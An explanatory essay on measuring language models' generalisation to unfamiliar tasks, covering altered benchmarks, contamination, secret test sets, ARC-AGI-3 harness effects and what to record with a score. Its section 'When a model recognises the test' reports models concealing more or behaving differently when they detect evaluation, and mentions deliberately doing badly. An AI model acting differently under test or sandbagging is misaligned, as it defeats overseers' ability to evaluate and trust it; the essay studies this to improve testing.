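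Generalisation can be easier in programming tasks. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. On combinations it had not trained on, such as a box that both rotates and moves, 60–70% of its programs passed every test. According to the paper, this was because the model could merge pieces of code without inventing a new line of reasoning. On qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths, its success rate stayed close to zero.

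Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player must combine given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and build expressions with new structures. They remained weaker on expressions with most of the operations in the right-hand part, such as 50 − (3 × (4 + 2)), than on other expressions of the same depth. The number of steps in a task is therefore not enough to predict whether a model can do it.

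The order of training also matters. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared two ways of training Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. Fine-tuning it directly on combined problems gave 10.46% accuracy in a zero-shot test, where memorised patterns were of little use. Teaching it the separate skills first and then using RL on combined problems gave 36.93%. However, direct fine-tuning did better on test problems from the training distribution, so a developer who looked only at that test would have picked the method that generalised worse.

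Practice at combining skills can carry over to longer problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematics problems in pairs, so that the model needed the answer to the first to solve the second. Models trained on these pairs also did better on chains of three problems than models trained on the original, separate problems.

Generalisation is still difficult when training omits a component that the new task needs. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models learned to build search trees, which organise items by a single number. The researchers then tested them on k-d trees, which organise points by several coordinates and require an extra operation, splitting the points along a chosen dimension. Training on search trees did not transfer strongly to k-d trees. This resembles the parity experiment in which the model had never seen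 position 5 at the second step.

Robots can also struggle to combine skills they have already learned. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) cites recent evidence of this in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. One remedy it describes is to generate attempts at new combinations and add the successful ones to the training data.

Such a remedy need not cover every combination. Suppose a model fails only when it has never seen two neighbouring operations together. With ten choices at each of five steps, there are 400 such pairs, and a random task includes any given pair with probability 1%. About 1,060 random tasks would then include every pair with 99% probability. That is 12 times the 86 tasks needed to cover the single operations, but only about 1% of the 100,000 possible tasks.

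## Testing language models on unfamiliar tasks

In the parity experiments, the researchers chose the training tasks themselves, so they knew which tasks were new to the model. People outside the companies that build large language models usually cannot know this, because developers train the models on trillions of tokens of text and mostly do not disclose what it contains. Even a full search of the text might not settle whether a task is new, because the same task can appear in other words, in another language or inside a longer problem. A model that scores well on a supposedly new task may therefore have seen the task in training.

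Testers have four main ways to give a language model unfamiliar tasks. They can alter familiar tasks, use problems written after the model's training ended, keep their questions secret, or train small models from scratch on data they control. Only the last method makes it certain which tasks are new, but it doesn't test the large model that people want to know about.

### Changing the rule of a familiar task

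Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed a condition in each of 11 tasks that language models often did well, but kept the general method of solution the same. One task was adding two-digit numbers. Someone who understands carrying can add 27 and 34 in base 10, where the answer is 61, and also in base 9, where it is 62 because 7 + 4 makes one nine with two left over.

A model might fail only because it did not understand the new condition, so the researchers added an easier check, such as asking for the next number in that base. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, passed this check 90% of the time in base 9. The table shows its accuracy on the additions when it worked step by step.

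| Number base | No worked examples | 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Without examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. Its accuracy thus depended on how common the base was, much as accuracy on facts depends on how often they appear in the training data. Other tasks showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 judged whether chess openings were legal with 87.8% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the researchers swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops.

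Wu and colleagues point out that the drop could overstate or understate the effect of unfamiliarity. Part of the drop may occur because the altered task is harder in itself, as base 11 needs an extra digit. The altered task may also appear in the training text, in which case the drop on a new task could be larger. They also found that models with higher accuracy under the usual conditions mostly had higher accuracy under the altered ones, so accuracy on an ordinary test partly predicts accuracy on less familiar versions of a task.

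This experiment used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so its scores don't show how current models would perform. Smaller models still showed the effect in 2025. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2% on problems with contrary-to-fact rules, and a 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

### Changing the numbers and the wording

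Changing the numbers in a word problem changes the input but, unlike moving from base 10 to base 9, keeps the same rule from inputs to outputs. A model that has learned the rule should therefore do equally well with the new numbers. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, by turning 100 of the problems into templates and filling in new names and numbers to make 50 variants of each.

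Of the 25 models tested, 21 did better on the original problems than on a typical set of variants. For a few models, including GPT-4o, the drop was negligible. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, such as a remark that five of the kiwis in a problem were a bit smaller than average, lowered accuracy by up to 65%. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data and could not reason formally.

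The agreement among 21 models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than the variants, nearly every model would do worse on the variants. Chance could also explain the variation between sets of variants that Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasized, which was over 12 points for one model and about 15 for another. If a model is right 80% of the time, chance alone can produce a range of up to about 18 points across 50 sets of 100 questions.

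Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. Długosz and colleagues then retested 20 of the models, using a statistical method that gives each of the 100 templates its own difficulty. Only eight models scored significantly differently on the variants, and the larger numbers accounted for half of those cases. For five of the eight, the difference was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats.

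This removes most of the support for a general claim about language models, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models had no drop. With 100 original questions, each question counts for one percentage point, so a real drop of two or three points would be easy to miss.

How well newer models perform depends on how the problems are altered. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems and found that the stronger models handled most changes of wording and format. Distracting information sharply reduced accuracy only for GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model. *GSM-SEM* (2026) changed the meaning of the problems as well as their surface details and still found lower accuracy, with the largest drops when several kinds of change were combined.

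Typing errors are a more ordinary shift, and they did more harm. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points on average under simulated keyboard errors when it reasoned at length before answering, the largest loss among the frontier models tested. The paper concludes that reasoning amplifies the damage, but with only 100 questions per task, a difference of a few points between the model's two modes could be chance.

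*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) makes much stranger changes to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. One version reverses the letters of each word. Another alternates the words of two problems, and the model has to solve only one of them. The prompt always explains how to recover the original text, which a person could do with pen and paper.

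GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, and open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) lost up to 54% on average. The failures included refusals and answers that reached the limit of 32,000 tokens, as well as mathematical errors. A model is more likely to reach that limit if it must first unscramble the text. The researchers therefore also gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open-weight models lost accuracy on this test too, even though the text was normal and the task familiar.

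A collection of failures also doesn't show how common they are. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of frontier models losing accuracy on altered competition problems, some of which an expert had edited to exploit mathematical conventions. These examples prove that weaknesses exist, but to estimate how often users would run into them, testers would have to draw the alterations from the kinds of change that occur in use.

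### New problems and secret problems

A problem written after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some model families were up to 8 points less accurate on the new problems than on the originals, which suggests they had trained on some of the originals. The best models of the time showed little difference. The same year, Naman Jain and colleagues introduced LiveCodeBench, which sorts programming problems by publication date. Some models did much worse on problems published after the models were released.

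Problems published after a model's training data was collected are new, but they may not test an unfamiliar task. Next year's competition problems may need the same techniques as last year's, and a new problem sometimes resembles an old one that is already online. Difficulty can also change from year to year, so a drop in accuracy on problems after a certain date should be compared with results from a model trained later, to check whether the problems became harder. Recent problems are also scarce, so accuracy estimates are imprecise. A model that solves 24 out of 30 has a 95% Wilson interval of 63% to 90%. By the time there are several hundred problems, newer models may have trained on the early ones.

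A test stays useful for longer if its tasks are kept secret. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning benchmarks, publishes practice tasks but reports top scores only on tasks it has not published. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says this is to reduce overfitting and contamination. One unpublished set is fully private, while another is only "semi-private" because testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to its developer's servers.

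Outsiders cannot check secret test questions for mistakes, and once the format is public, developers can still produce thousands of similar tasks and train models on them. The test then measures performance on unseen examples of a type of task the model has practised, but the tester wanted to know how much that differs from performance on a new type of task.

### Step-by-step reasoning in small models

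*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, still works when the task, length or format differs from training. The researchers trained models from scratch so that they would know what was in the training data.

Each task applies two operations in a row to a string of letters. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. The model has to write the string after each operation. The table gives the share of test cases in which it got both strings right.

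| Test task | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| One familiar and one new operation | 0% |
| Only new operations | 0% |

A correct answer was not evidence of correct written reasoning, and correct reasoning was not evidence of a correct answer. After training on three of the four possible pairs of operations, a model tested on the fourth always wrote the correct intermediate step but almost never the correct answer. A model trained on the two different operations in one order and tested on them in the other wrote the wrong intermediate step but the right answer, which is possible because both orders give the same final string.

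Changes of length had a similar effect. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters so that the output had the length seen in training. Models trained only on problems with a certain number of steps failed on problems with more or fewer steps. Adding, deleting or replacing parts of the prompt also reduced accuracy, most when the changes affected the letters or the names of the operations.

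Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain this. For error rates, it states that

error rate under Q ≤ training error + 2 × TV(P, Q) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n)

where TV is the total variation distance, which is never more than 1. The theorem adds little to the experiments. If the test tasks never occur in training, TV is 1 and the limit exceeds 200%, which is compatible with perfect accuracy as well as complete failure. The last term is also Hoeffding's margin for a model fixed in advance, so the inequality can fail for a trained model, such as a program that merely memorises its training examples.

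The researchers trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, anticipating the usual objection that experiments on small models provide little evidence about large ones. These models all behaved similarly. The researchers also fine-tuned two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and saw the same trends. Size alone therefore probably doesn't explain the results, at least within this range.

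The small number of training tasks is a more serious limitation. Two operations and two steps give only four combinations. Training on three of them includes both operations at both steps, which satisfies the coverage condition for composed tasks, but a network can also fit those three by learning a separate procedure for each. The transformer in the parity experiment, which succeeded on a pair of positions it had never seen together, had trained on 112 tasks. Large language models train on far more, so they should be more likely to learn reusable steps.

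A model also learned the missing combination quickly when examples of it made up as little as 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their letter tasks lack the richness of language and that they cannot measure how much a test question differs from a commercial model's undisclosed training data. Their results show that fluent reasoning steps can fail to generalise, but not how often this happens in a model trained on most of the web.

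### ARC-AGI-3 and its two readings

ARC Prize's third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, tests large models on small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games at the launch in March 2026.

The score for each level compares the model with the second-best of ten first-time human players. It is the number of actions that person needed divided by the number the model needed, with the result squared and capped at 100%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Because the score depends on efficiency, a score of 60% does not mean that the model solved 60% of the games.

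The best frontier model scored 0.37% in the launch report and 0.50% in ARC Prize's April revision. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that by July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. An EconoTimes report from late October 2026 gives no higher verified score for the standard test.

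Astra's other reported score, 99.9%, comes from a different harness, the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores on the semi-private games at each reasoning-effort setting.

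| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's scores on the same games thus ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%. Memory made a bigger difference than reasoning effort, which suggests that Astra did worse in the standard test in large part because it lacked a good record of what it had already worked out. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

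OpenAI had already argued in July that the standard test put its models at a disadvantage. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better with retained reasoning and condensed histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3%. This is nearly five times the earlier 7.8%, more than the tripling OpenAI reported, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

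François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark, but that software containing knowledge of the benchmark is unfair. This distinction makes sense for predicting performance in use, because if customers get the memory features, a test without them measures a different system. The standard harness is still better for comparing models from different companies.

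ARC Prize considers Astra's result a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation. The scored games were not public, and the model had to discover their rules by playing. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could solve the games. Astra also created a compact notation for each game to record objects, rules and planned moves.

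In an earlier test, with a harness that researchers made by hand, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game they knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This result makes it less likely that strategies for particular games explain a model's success on dozens of unseen games. A model that does well on that many must have learned something that transfers between them.

Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 may instead come from training aimed at this kind of game. It was the first Claude model developed after the format was published, and Anthropic has not explained the gain. Developers could have built similar games and rewarded models for exploring them well. The Decoder cites results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move,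 but it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on the genre, though his benchmark cannot show what data Anthropic used. It is also a single private benchmark, and these results are for Opus 5, not Astra. The main argument that Astra received targeted training is that its developers had the opportunity, since the format had been public for over five months.

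The two readings are compatible. In Raventós and colleagues' regression experiment, a transformer trained on enough tasks learned to solve unseen tasks from the same distribution. Training on many games could likewise give a model the ability to learn new games of that type. The ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence that Astra has this ability, but much weaker evidence that it can learn unfamiliar tasks in general. ARC Prize stresses that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real problems, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. A better test would use a type of task that nobody had published before the model's training ended.

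### When a model recognises the test

Even a test with perfectly representative tasks can fail to predict a model's behaviour in use if the model can detect that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Test prompts often contain clues, such as invented company names, unusually tidy files or a question with one checkable answer, and a model may respond differently to prompts with these clues.

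The size of the effect depends on two things. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it takes for tests and 6% of the cases it takes for real use. If it recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real requests for tests, then

- in the test, it misbehaves in 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.0% of cases
- in use, it misbehaves in 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 6% = 5.5% of cases

As with the night images, the 3.5-point difference is a 5-point gap in behaviour multiplied by a 70-point gap in how often the model classifies a prompt as a test. More test prompts of the same kind would not reduce this difference.

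In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well language models could distinguish tests from real use. They showed the models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and asked for the probability that each was a test. When a test transcript was compared with a real one, the best model had given the test the higher probability about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The models could recognise many tests when asked directly, but these results don't show that they do so unprompted or act on it.

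The same year, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research studied the effect on behaviour by editing what models had written in their reasoning about being tested. Models concealed less when their reasoning mentioned a test, and more when the researchers removed such remarks. Anthropic also reported that suppressing a model's internal signs of test recognition made some kinds of misbehaviour more common. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* stated that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from deployment.

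The problem is greatest for tests of conduct, because a model that recognises a test can usually behave better than it otherwise would. It can't solve a problem that is beyond it, though it may put in more effort during a test or deliberately do badly. Testers can reduce the difference between tests and real use by building tests from real requests, with the users' permission. They can also compare the model's behaviour on cases it recognises as tests with its behaviour on cases it doesn't, but the two groups may differ in other ways.

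### What to record with a score

Testers who want a score to support a claim about new tasks should record enough for a reader to judge what was new.

- The dates when training data collection ended, when people wrote the questions, and when the format and any similar questions became public.
- What differs from familiar tasks: the inputs, the rule, or the way known steps combine. The score on the unaltered version belongs beside it, with evidence from human players or solvers that the altered version is not simply harder.
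- How the testers chose the tasks and how many are independent. The 5,000 variants in GSM-Symbolic come from only 100 problems, so the error bars must allow for the groups.
- The exact model and everything around it, including the harness, memory, tools, reasoning effort, number of attempts and token limit.
- Refusals and unfinished answers, separately from wrong ones.
- How often the model recognised the test, and how often it mistakes real requests for tests.

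For Astra, this would replace "62.7% on new tasks" with something like "62.7% for efficiency on unpublished games of a published type, at maximum effort, with only its own notes as memory". A company considering the model for another use could then see how much it would still have to assume.
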